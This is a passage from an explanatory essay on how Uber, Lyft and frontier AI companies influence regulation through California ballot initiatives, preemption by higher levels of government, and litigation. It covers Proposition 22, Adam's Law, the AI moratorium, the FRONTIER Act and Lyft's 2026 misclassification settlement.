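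Courts can also object to how a sponsor describes its measure. In Nevada, Uber backed an initiative that would have capped lawyers' fees in civil cases at 20 percent of what the client recovers. The state's supreme court unanimously blocked it because the description of its effects was misleading. By then, Uber had spent $5 million on it and more than 200,000 people had signed, according to *Uber's Ballot Initiative* by the law firm DK Law. Uber then made a deal in the legislature that lowered the insurance it had to carry from $1.5 million to $1 million and included a six-year truce. In California, the attorney general writes the title and summary that voters read. The sponsors of Proposition 22 sued to change them in 2020 and lost.

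A cap on spending would do the most to weaken this method, but the US Supreme Court has ruled out the most obvious kinds. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money on most ballot questions. Three years later, in *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley*, it rejected a $250 limit on contributions to ballot committees. The Court allows limits on contributions to candidates because the money may corrupt them, a risk it does not see in ballot measures. States may still require disclosure, which is how the public learned of the $30 million deposits.

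No federal ruling requires California to let a ballot measure's sponsors set the legislative vote needed to amend it, so the state could change that rule. If its constitution capped the threshold at two-thirds, an industry could still win at the ballot, but a later legislature would have a realistic chance of correcting the result.

### The ballot as a threat

A company can benefit from a ballot measure that never reaches the voters. In California, the sponsors of an initiative may withdraw it until the secretary of state certifies that it has qualified. A sponsor can therefore collect signatures, show that it has the money for a campaign, and offer to withdraw the measure in exchange for a law. CalMatters (2026) describes a scramble before the June deadline in every election cycle, because legislative leaders would often rather compromise than risk a vote.

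Uber did this in 2026, after gathering enough signatures for a constitutional amendment that would have guaranteed people hurt in car accidents at least 75 percent of any money they recovered, in effect capping their lawyers' fees at 25 percent. The amendment would also have limited what victims could recover for some medical costs and barred certain financial ties between lawyers and doctors (California Secretary of State, 2026). It would have applied to all car accidents in the state, including those that didn't involve Uber.

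Critics said that lawyers would turn away small or difficult cases if the cap passed. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, responded with an initiative that would have made ride-hailing companies more liable for sexual misconduct during rides. It also qualified for the ballot. Uber had set aside about $78 million for the campaign, and the lawyers had raised about $77 million.

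The two sides settled, and both initiatives came off the ballot on June 25, 2026, when the governor signed their compromise, SB 623. The law does not cap fees, but it limits what a passenger can recover for treatment on a medical lien, an arrangement in which the doctor waits for payment until the lawsuit ends. Balestrieri, Rich and colleagues (2026), in *California Enacts SB 623, Avoids Ballot Fight on Personal Injury Recovery*, explain that the limit is the 70th percentile of what providers in the area bill for similar services, and that it applies only to ride-hailing accidents from January 2027. Lawyers may no longer refer clients to medical providers in which they have certain interests. Uber must renew its drivers' background checks every year and reject people with certain convictions.

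Uber gave up the part of its measure that would have hurt trial lawyers most and kept a narrower rule that lowers its own costs. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that had opposed the initiative, called the deal "a fair balance." The result suggests that 2020 went differently because the unions had little to trade. They had a tenth of the companies' money and no competing measure to withdraw.

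### The AI child-safety initiatives

The first major attempt by a frontier AI company to use a California initiative concerned children who talk to chatbots. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, sponsored a bill prohibiting companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. A companion chatbot is one that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, a definition that covers some general-purpose products. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. He signed a milder bill, SB 243, which required companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours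 that they were talking to an AI.

Common Sense Media then proposed its stricter rules as a ballot initiative. In December OpenAI proposed a rival initiative that largely copied SB 243. CalMatters (2026) reported that, under the terms of both initiatives, only the one with more votes would take effect if voters approved both. OpenAI's milder measure could therefore have blocked the stricter one even if most voters had approved the stricter one.

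OpenAI's version would also have written the existing rules into the state constitution. Senator Steve Padilla, who had sponsored SB 243, complained that strengthening them would then take a two-thirds vote of both houses. In his office's statement, *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, he called the initiative an attempt to "hijack" his law. Like the seven-eighths clause of Proposition 22, it would have used a modest concession to make larger ones harder to obtain.

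The two sponsors merged their measures on January 9, 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the combined text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children, and it banned advertising aimed at children. Common Sense Media gave up its original measure's ban on smartphones in schools and its rule keeping minors away from chatbots capable of sexual conversation. As a constitutional amendment, the combined measure needed 874,641 signatures by late June.

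James Steyer, the nonprofit's chief executive, said he would pursue every route "from the legislature to the ballot." Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that he said quick legislation would save the cost of a campaign. Other child-safety groups thought he had bargained badly. Two of them wrote to lawmakers that the text protected children only from "severe harms," which left out much emotional distress, and that it might weaken existing consumer law. John Bennett, who led one of the groups, told reporters that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* also quotes him as puzzled that an advocate would start from a compromise instead of following the usual tactic of proposing something very strong and negotiating it down in the legislature.

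OpenAI soon stopped the campaign, a decision that Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, and the AI policy nonprofit Encode AI welcomed on February 12. But the company kept its ballot committee, and in March more than two dozen organizations asked it to dissolve the committee and withdraw fully. One signatory, the privacy group EPIC (2026), argued that the initiative would have limited families' ability to sue. Adam Billen of Encode AI told Decrypt that the paused measure and the committee's $10 million were still affecting talks in Sacramento, the state capital.

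He had a stake in the outcome, but his view has some support. A legislative analysis from July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), states that lawmakers' new bills were intended to build on the framework in the abandoned initiative.

OpenAI has not given a full public account of why it stopped. Its position was weaker than Uber's in 2020. Five companies financed Proposition 22 and could tell customers that a familiar service might disappear. OpenAI had one partner and faced organized opposition from child-safety groups and, by EPIC's count, at least seven lawsuits from families over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. It also had less to lose in the legislature, since the rules under discussion did not threaten its whole business.

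Critics of AI companies can also use the initiative process. Another measure proposed for 2026 would have created a state commission with the power to slow or stop the development of a model it suspected of posing a catastrophic risk. Two more targeted nonprofits that restructure as for-profit companies, as OpenAI had planned to do.

### How Adam's Law was negotiated

Padilla and two Assembly members, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, carried the new bill, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. The state senate passed the bill 39 to 0. In July the Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations opposed it unless it was amended, mainly because of the cost of compliance.

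OpenAI lobbied to shape the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had concentrated on stopping state AI laws a year earlier, and describes negotiations that sometimes grew heated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved." *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a company that excludes minors escapes most of the duties but must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Forlini therefore slightly overstates the exemption in writing that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it does not allow users under 18.

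The bill's authors amended it on Friday, August 28, three days before its final passage. One change narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue. The July text let minors who suffered actual harm, or their parents, seek both compensation and punitive damages. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) summarizes press reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach Newsom that week, though a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly. Nobody has shown that Altman's approach produced the amendment, and several other companies also wanted changes. OpenAI (2026) told the governor that it "strongly supports" the bill in a letter dated the same day as the amendments.

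The final law also weakened the duty to warn parents. In July, the bill required a company to notify a parent with a linked account within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. Under the final law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must either notify the parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. But OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. In its letter, the company called a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers, yet the law requires companies to switch that memory off by default for children.

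Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10, 2026, along with 12 other bills on children's internet use, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of its duties begin in July 2027. A company that makes a companion chatbot available to children will have to assess the risks before releasing it, submit to independent audits and offer parental controls. A company that does not determine its users' ages must apply the protections for minors to everyone. Because Adam's Law is an ordinary statute, a simple majority in each house can pass a bill to strengthen or weaken it, which neither of OpenAI's initiatives would have allowed.

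## Moving the decision to a higher level of government

Congress could override Adam's Law by passing a federal law that bars states from regulating chatbots. This is called preemption, in which a higher level of government prevents a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. Companies often seek preemption after losing at the lower level.

Typically, a city adopts a rule that a company dislikes, and the company asks the state legislature for a statewide rule, usually a weaker one, that forbids cities to add to it. Once the governor signs, the city's rule has no effect, even if the city's voters approved it. American cities get their powers from their state, so a legislature can take most of those powers back by an ordinary vote. Congress can likewise override state rules on subjects that the Constitution assigns to it, such as interstate commerce.

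A higher level of government can set a floor, a minimum standard that lower governments may exceed. Companies prefer a ceiling, which stops lower governments from adopting stricter rules.

Moving the decision also changes who has influence over it. Uber could lobby one state capitol instead of dozens of city halls, while taxi owners and drivers' groups had mostly organized city by city. Most state legislators answer to voters outside the city whose rule is in dispute.

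### Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to phase in fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft were using private firms that searched records by name and Social Security number. The two companies argued that fingerprinting would slow recruitment, and that police databases often list an arrest without noting that the person was never convicted. Supporters of the ordinance replied that fingerprints could identify applicants who gave a false name.

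Uber and Lyft paid for a petition to replace the ordinance with rules they preferred. The council declined to adopt those rules, so voters decided the question on May 7, 2016, as Proposition 1. The companies spent more than $8 million, many times what their opponents had, and lost with about 44 percent of the vote. Turnout was low, and they spent roughly $200 for each vote they won. Both companies stopped service in Austin two days later.

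Other services, including the local nonprofit RideAustin, soon replaced them and fingerprinted their drivers. Uber was operating under fingerprint rules in New York and Houston at the time, so it could have complied in Austin too. This suggests that it left partly to discourage other cities from copying the ordinance.

The companies then turned to the Texas legislature. By 2016, 20 Texas cities had their own ride-hailing rules, and supporters of a state bill, HB 100, said this patchwork drove businesses away. The state House passed the bill 110 to 37, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 29, 2017. It required each company to hold a state permit and check its drivers' records every year, but did not require fingerprinting. Uber and Lyft resumed service in Austin the same day. The law overrode the result of an election that the companies had forced in Austin little more than a year earlier,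 in which voters rejected the companies' rules.

It is hard to say how much safety Austin's passengers lost, but some evidence from Massachusetts suggests that the companies' own checks were lenient. In 2017, the state checked about 71,000 drivers whom the companies had already approved and rejected more than 8,000, many for problems with their licenses. The state did not use fingerprints either, so its results support stricter public checks in general more than Austin's fingerprinting in particular.

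### What the state laws had in common

By 2022, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labor unions, 44 states had restricted their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Colorado was first, in 2014, and 31 others followed in the next two years. Some of these laws are narrow. California's only stops cities from requiring a driver to hold more than one business license, and South Dakota's covers only insurance. But most forbid cities to tax the companies, license them, set their fares or impose operating requirements, though about a dozen make an exception for airports. In Alaska, cities can't regulate ride-hailing, but they can ban it if their voters agree.

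The laws resemble one another partly because many legislatures worked from the same text. In 2014 the American Legislative Exchange Council, in which companies and mostly Republican legislators write model bills, began circulating a model bill for ride-hailing. Dozens of states adopted parts of it, often word for word. Under one clause, a company "shall not be deemed to control, direct, or manage" its drivers or their cars unless a written contract provides otherwise. Part A of the ABC test concerns control, so a legislator who thought the bill was about insurance and licensing was also weakening drivers' later claims to be employees. The Economic Policy Institute found that the laws of 34 states contain language meant to define drivers as nonemployees.

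Democrats passed such laws too, in Colorado, Delaware and California, where they controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers. Most states also gave something in return for the powers they took from cities, typically statewide rules on insurance and licensing. Few states left the companies with no rules at all, so cities usually complained that the state's rules were too weak.

A few cities kept their authority. New York State exempted New York City, which set minimum pay for drivers in 2018. Illinois set minimum standards that cities can exceed, so Chicago can limit drivers to 10 hours on the road in any 24. Seattle adopted a pay standard in 2020, when Washington had no state law on the subject, but in 2022 the legislature took over the field and replaced the city's standard with one that the Economic Policy Institute describes as weaker. But the Drivers Union, a Teamsters affiliate,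 supported the state law, which also gave drivers paid sick leave and workers' compensation.

### The ten-year moratorium

Frontier AI companies have asked Congress to override state laws, as state legislatures overrode city rules. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to a large budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. It exempted general laws that applied equally to other products. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there.

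The moratorium contained no federal safety rule. It would have replaced the state laws it blocked with "essentially nothing," in the words of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

In the Senate, Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets a bill pass by simple majority but allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium.

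Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The moratorium's supporters had given up by then, so the count is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption itself.

AI companies disagreed about the moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the moratorium in a newspaper essay, calling it too blunt, and proposed a national transparency standard instead.

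### The executive order of December 2025

That autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They dropped the attempt in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

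President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had such laws. It also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their existing powers could override state rules, and directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was not to override state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own purchases of AI.

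OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for national rules to replace state ones. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had told reporters the week before that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt. But wanting a national standard did not mean endorsing this order, which created none. State AI laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or the state itself abandoned them.

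### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, but this draft paired preemption with federal duties for developers earning more than $500 million a year. Those companies would have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and hire a federally licensed auditor, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would require audits twice a year, but Trahan's summary gives no interval.

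In return, for three years no state could enforce a law specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how companies deploy AI and how people use it. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists a California law on training data among those the draft would preempt, and says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft itself did not distinguish between the two groups of laws. A state could no longer strengthen a law that Congress had federalized, although its attorney general could help enforce the federal version.

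Almost nobody was satisfied with the draft. House Democrats' own commission on AI rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn existing minimum standards into a maximum. Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counted 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it," and advised Congress to pass something similar with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

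The sponsors did roughly that in late July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table compares the June draft with the new bill, using Trahan's summary of the draft and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill.

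| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| State laws blocked | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None listed |
| Who needs an outside audit | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years |
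| Extra scrutiny for the largest | None listed | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organization |
| Emergency power over a model | None listed | The commerce secretary may suspend or restrict it for up to 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding |

Several critics changed their minds, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft over preemption but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, includes his comment among endorsements from policy groups and researchers, but none from a frontier AI company.

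Others wanted more changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and said the bill gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing auditors. Agencies often miss such deadlines, and if preemption began first, states would lose their rules before the federal ones were complete.

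By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither text. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan had published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. Any bill not passed by the end of this Congress in early January lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Axios expected in June that a Democratic House would start from the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan one. Senate Democrats were still debating how to move quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (Associated Press, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the election could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

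### The case for one national rule

A frontier company usually trains a model once and releases it across the country. Training a separate version for each state is impractical, so a strict rule on development in California or New York would in practice apply nationwide, even though residents of other states cannot vote for the legislators who write it. Two large states could also impose conflicting requirements.

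Separate state laws also cost money to follow, because a company may have to meet different definitions, forms and deadlines for the same incident. Cost is a weak objection where a law covers only the largest developers, which can easily afford the lawyers. It is a stronger objection to California's law on training data, which also applies to startups and open-source developers, as Trahan's office noted.

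Expertise may be the best reason to prefer federal regulation. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires specialists, who are scarce, and sometimes classified information. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, compared with its current $15 million. It would also have let the center pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Few states could match those resources, and none could suspend a dangerous model nationwide.

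All of these arguments assume that a federal rule exists. The 2025 moratorium would have removed the protections in the patchwork of state laws without requiring Congress to replace them. It would also have ended the state experiments on which Trahan and Obernolte later built their draft in Congress. A federal rule can also be worthless if the administration declines to enforce it. The June draft would let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard so that, in the words of Trahan's office, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure."

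Congress could follow Illinois and set a floor. States could then respond to a new danger without waiting for Washington, but companies would lose the uniformity they want. A ceiling is defensible for rules on how companies build and test frontier models if the federal rule is at least as strong as the state laws it displaces and takes effect first. A ceiling is much harder to justify for chatbots used by children or software that screens job applicants, because a company can change how it offers a product in one state without retraining the model.

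### Why Congress was harder to persuade than the states

The argument for uniform rules is weaker for ride-hailing than for frontier AI. A ride usually begins and ends in one metropolitan area, and Uber already adjusted its fares and services city by city. Yet ride-hailing companies won preemption in most states within three years of Colorado's law, while AI companies had won none from Congress. The strength of the argument therefore can't explain the difference.

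Part of the explanation is that a state ride-hailing law usually made a popular service clearly legal and set some insurance and safety rules, so a legislator could vote for it as a form of regulation. The moratorium included nothing comparable that senators could defend to their constituents. Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, has since proposed a bill that would preempt state laws on catastrophic risk. According to a summary from her office, the bill would also require large frontier developers to manage those risks and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Her change of position, like Public Knowledge's, suggests that much of the resistance was to preempting state laws without setting a federal standard to replace them.

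The procedure was also less favorable to AI companies. Ride-hailing companies had 50 state legislatures to approach, and a defeat in one did them little harm. In Hawaii they failed for several years before winning broad preemption in 2022. AI companies need Congress, where most bills require 60 of 100 Senate votes. Their allies therefore turned to budget and defense bills, which pass more reliably, though controversial additions to those bills set off hurried fights.

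Cities were also weaker opponents than states. Austin had only a few members in the Texas legislature. States have governors and attorneys general with national audiences, and every senator depends on a statewide electorate. Many officials who opposed AI preemption were Republicans defending their own states' laws, which made the issue hard to turn into a party-line vote.

Public opinion probably mattered as well, though it is harder to weigh. Uber's passengers wanted the service and could see a benefit in a law that secured it. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent distrust the leaders of AI companies. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half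 of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Culpepper expects business to lose power in this kind of noisy politics. However, neither poll shows whether voters support preemption, because a voter who wants guardrails may be happy for Congress to provide them.

The companies may still get a national rule. Their campaign in Congress was only about 19 months old in December 2026, and preemption had become easier for safety groups to accept. But the terms had also become stricter for the companies. In 2025 they could hope for ten years without most state AI laws and no new obligations in return, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits and let the federal government suspend their models.

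## Lawsuits, arbitration clauses and settlements

A company that can't stop a rule in a legislature may still fight it in court. Uber and Lyft wrote contracts that kept most drivers' claims out of court. They and their allies also sued to overturn new rules and used appeals to delay complying with rules that remained in force.

### Keeping claims out of court

Arbitration is a private hearing before someone the parties pay to decide their dispute, and courts rarely review the outcome. Uber's contract sent drivers' disputes to arbitration unless the driver opted out within 30 days. It also contained a class-action waiver, so each driver had to bring a claim alone. Few lawyers will take a single driver's claim for $2,000 in gasoline, although many would take a case that combined 240,000 such claims.

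In *O'Connor v. Uber*, drivers sued in 2013 to recover their expenses and the tips that Uber had told passengers were included in the fare. In late 2015 Judge Edward Chen let the case go ahead on behalf of 240,000 Californian drivers, as he recounts in *Yucesoy v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2019). He had found Uber's arbitration agreement invalid because it made drivers give up their rights under the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), a California law that lets workers sue for penalties on the state's behalf. Uber appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief urging the appeals court to enforce the agreement.

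While the appeal was pending, Uber offered the drivers $84 million, plus $16 million that depended on how its stock-market launch went. Their claims were worth up to $854.5 million, and most drivers would have received less than $100. Chen thought even a 90 percent discount might be fair, since the appeals court could well send nearly everyone to arbitration. But he rejected the deal in August 2016 because it settled the PAGA claims for 0.1 percent of their potential value. Lyft settled a similar suit that year for $27 million, after another judge had turned down $12.25 million as too small, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge in California Approves Lyft's $27M Driver Settlement Deal* (2016).

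Chen's fear about the appeal proved correct. In December 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that judges could strike out the PAGA waiver and enforce the rest of the agreement. In May 2018 the US Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* that employers may impose class-action waivers, and that September the Ninth Circuit broke up the *O'Connor* class. Only about 13,600 drivers in California and Massachusetts could still take part, because they had opted out of arbitration or Uber had no record that they had accepted it. They shared $20 million. Chen noted that if half of them filed claims, the average payment after lawyers' fees would be about $2,200.

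The other drivers had to arbitrate individually. Their lawyer, Shannon Liss-Riordan, told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that it was "a myth" that the right to opt out made such agreements voluntary. Chen gave the deal final approval in August 2019, which ended the case without a ruling on whether drivers were employees.

Arbitration also cost Uber more than it had probably expected. Lawyers began filing thousands of individual claims, and the company owed fees on each one. Before its stock-market launch in 2019, Uber disclosed that more than 60,000 drivers had demanded arbitration and that settling most of their claims would cost between $146 million and $170 million, more than its rejected 2016 offer. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate 5,010 couriers' claims under its own clause, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. But an arbitrator's decision binds only the parties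 to it, so no number of these cases could have established that drivers in general were employees.

### Why public officials could sue

An arbitration clause binds only the people who agree to it, and California's attorney general and labor commissioner had not agreed to one with Uber or Lyft. When they sued in 2020, the companies argued that the state was really seeking money for drivers who had promised to arbitrate. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2023 because the officials were enforcing state law on the public's behalf. It relied on *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), in which the US Supreme Court let a federal agency seek compensation for a worker who had agreed to arbitrate.

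Third parties injured by drivers are in a similar position. In July 2026 a New York appeals court revived a motorist's claim against Uber over a rear-end collision because the company had not proved that its driver was an independent contractor, according to Human Resources Director's *Uber can't dodge lawsuit by calling driver an independent contractor* (2026). The claim can now go to trial.

Public officials in other states have also recovered money. New York's attorney general obtained $328 million from the two companies in 2023, as AP reported in *Uber and Lyft will pay $328 million to settle wage theft claims* (2023), and Massachusetts settled the following year for $175 million. But such cases depend on officials willing to bring them, and voters can replace those officials.

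### Attacking the rule itself

On December 30, 2019, two days before AB 5 took effect, Uber, the delivery company Postmates and two drivers asked a federal court to block it. In *Olson v. California*, they argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. They pointed out that it exempted some apps that matched customers with dog walkers or handymen but not apps for rides and deliveries, and that the legislator who wrote it had been openly hostile to Uber.

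A trial judge dismissed the suit. Three Ninth Circuit judges revived the equal-protection claim in March 2023, but a larger panel of the court rejected it in June 2024. For economic regulation, courts ask only whether a legislature could have had a rational reason for the distinction it made. The larger panel found one, because legislators could have thought that misclassification was a bigger problem in rides and deliveries than in dog walking. By then Proposition 22 had exempted the companies' drivers. The suit still mattered in case the California Supreme Court struck down that measure, but the court upheld it in *Castellanos* a month later.

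The companies' allies did better in Seattle, whose council had voted unanimously in 2015 to let drivers bargain collectively. The Chamber of Commerce sued on behalf of Uber, Lyft and others. KQED's *How Uber Thwarts Drivers' Organizing Efforts* describes the Chamber's argument that drivers are independent businesses, so negotiating their pay together is price fixing, which federal antitrust law forbids.

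A state can permit conduct that antitrust law would otherwise prohibit, but it must clearly adopt that policy and actively supervise the result. In May 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Washington State had done neither for Seattle's ordinance on collective bargaining by drivers. State statutes let cities regulate taxis and similar services, but they did not cover bargaining over what drivers paid Uber to use its app, and city officials, not state officials, would have supervised the bargaining. The court sent the case back to the trial judge. Seattle removed pay from the subjects of bargaining in 2019, and the case later ended without a final ruling on whether the ordinance broke antitrust law. Drivers never won a contract under the ordinance. The Massachusetts and California bargaining laws assign supervision to state officials.

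The economist Marshall Steinbaum told KQED that using antitrust law against drivers was "ridiculous," because its purpose was to break up monopolies. The argument also creates a problem for Uber, because if drivers are separate businesses, a company that sets the fare for all of them looks like the organizer of a price-fixing scheme. Spencer Meyer, a passenger, made this claim in a 2015 lawsuit against Uber's chief executive. An appeals court sent the case to arbitration, where Uber won.

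### The 2020 injunction

In May 2020, California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft. On August 10, the judge issued the order that led the companies to threaten to leave the state, and gave them ten days to appeal. The Court of Appeal suspended the order on August 20, hours before the companies were due to shut down.

According to Axios' *The fight over turning gig workers into gig employees*, Uber had published estimates that reclassifying drivers as employees would raise prices by 25 to 111 percent, cut trips by 23 to 59 percent, and reduce the number of drivers active in a quarter from 209,000 to 51,000. Uber was campaigning to keep its exemption, and the wide ranges show how much the estimates depended on its assumptions. The fall in driver numbers also overstates the loss of work, because many drivers worked only a few hours a week and a smaller workforce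 would have worked longer hours.

Uber and Lyft lost the appeal on October 22, but the injunction was to stay suspended for some weeks after the ruling, and voters passed Proposition 22 before the suspension ended. The measure took effect on December 16, and the judge dissolved the injunction the following April, so the companies did not have to make any drivers employees despite losing in two courts.

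The state still wanted compensation for the years before Proposition 22, and the companies again gained time from an argument they lost. Lyft's annual report for 2025 gives the dates in a note on *Commitments and Contingencies*. The trial court paused the state's cases in December 2022 while the companies appealed its refusal to order arbitration. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, the California Supreme Court declined to hear the matter, and the pause ended in July 2024. The US Supreme Court turned down Lyft's last petition that October.

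### What delay cost Lyft

On October 1, 2026, Lyft agreed to pay $272.5 million to settle claims that it misclassified people who drove for it in California between April 2016 and December 15, 2020. About 87 percent of the money, at least $237 million, will go to drivers according to their hours and miles, Maxwell reported in *Lyft Agrees to $272.5 Million Settlement In California Driver Misclassification Lawsuit* (2026). The agreement, which needed the San Francisco Superior Court's approval, allows Lyft to pay over four years and does not require it to make anyone an employee. Lyft maintains that it classified its drivers properly. The parallel case against Uber, which has more drivers, remained unresolved when Lyft settled.

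More than 1,600 drivers had filed wage claims with the labor commissioner, and their miles will count double, according to Claims Journal's *Lyft to Pay $272.5 Million to Settle California Driver Misclassification Claims* (2026). Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group, complained that it had filed claims worth $434 million for about 1,900 Lyft drivers alone. That is about $228,000 each, so the claims presumably include large penalties as well as unpaid wages.

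The table compares the settlement, which covers 4.7 years, with Barclays' 2019 estimate of what employing the drivers would have cost Lyft. Lyft will pay long after the work was done, and money paid later costs a company less, so the table also shows the settlement discounted by 5 percent a year over ten years. Ten years is roughly the time between the middle of the period covered and the middle of a four-year payment schedule.

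| Lyft in California | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Settlement | $58 million |
| Settlement, discounted for late payment | $36 million |
| Extra payroll taxes and training if drivers were employees | $127 million |

Lyft was smaller in 2016 than in 2019, and the pandemic cut its business in 2020. If its average year was half the size of 2019, compliance would have cost about $64 million, close to the undiscounted settlement. Delay also had other costs, including legal fees and the $48.9 million Lyft gave to the Proposition 22 campaign. But Barclays' figure omits some costs of compliance, including vehicle expenses, which alone would have been large. At the 2020 federal rate of 57.5 cents a mile, $237 million would cover about 412 million miles, or 1,350 miles for each of the roughly 305,000 people who drove for Lyft in California in 2019. Many drove far more than that, so delay was very probably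 cheaper than compliance, even before counting what Proposition 22 was worth in later years.

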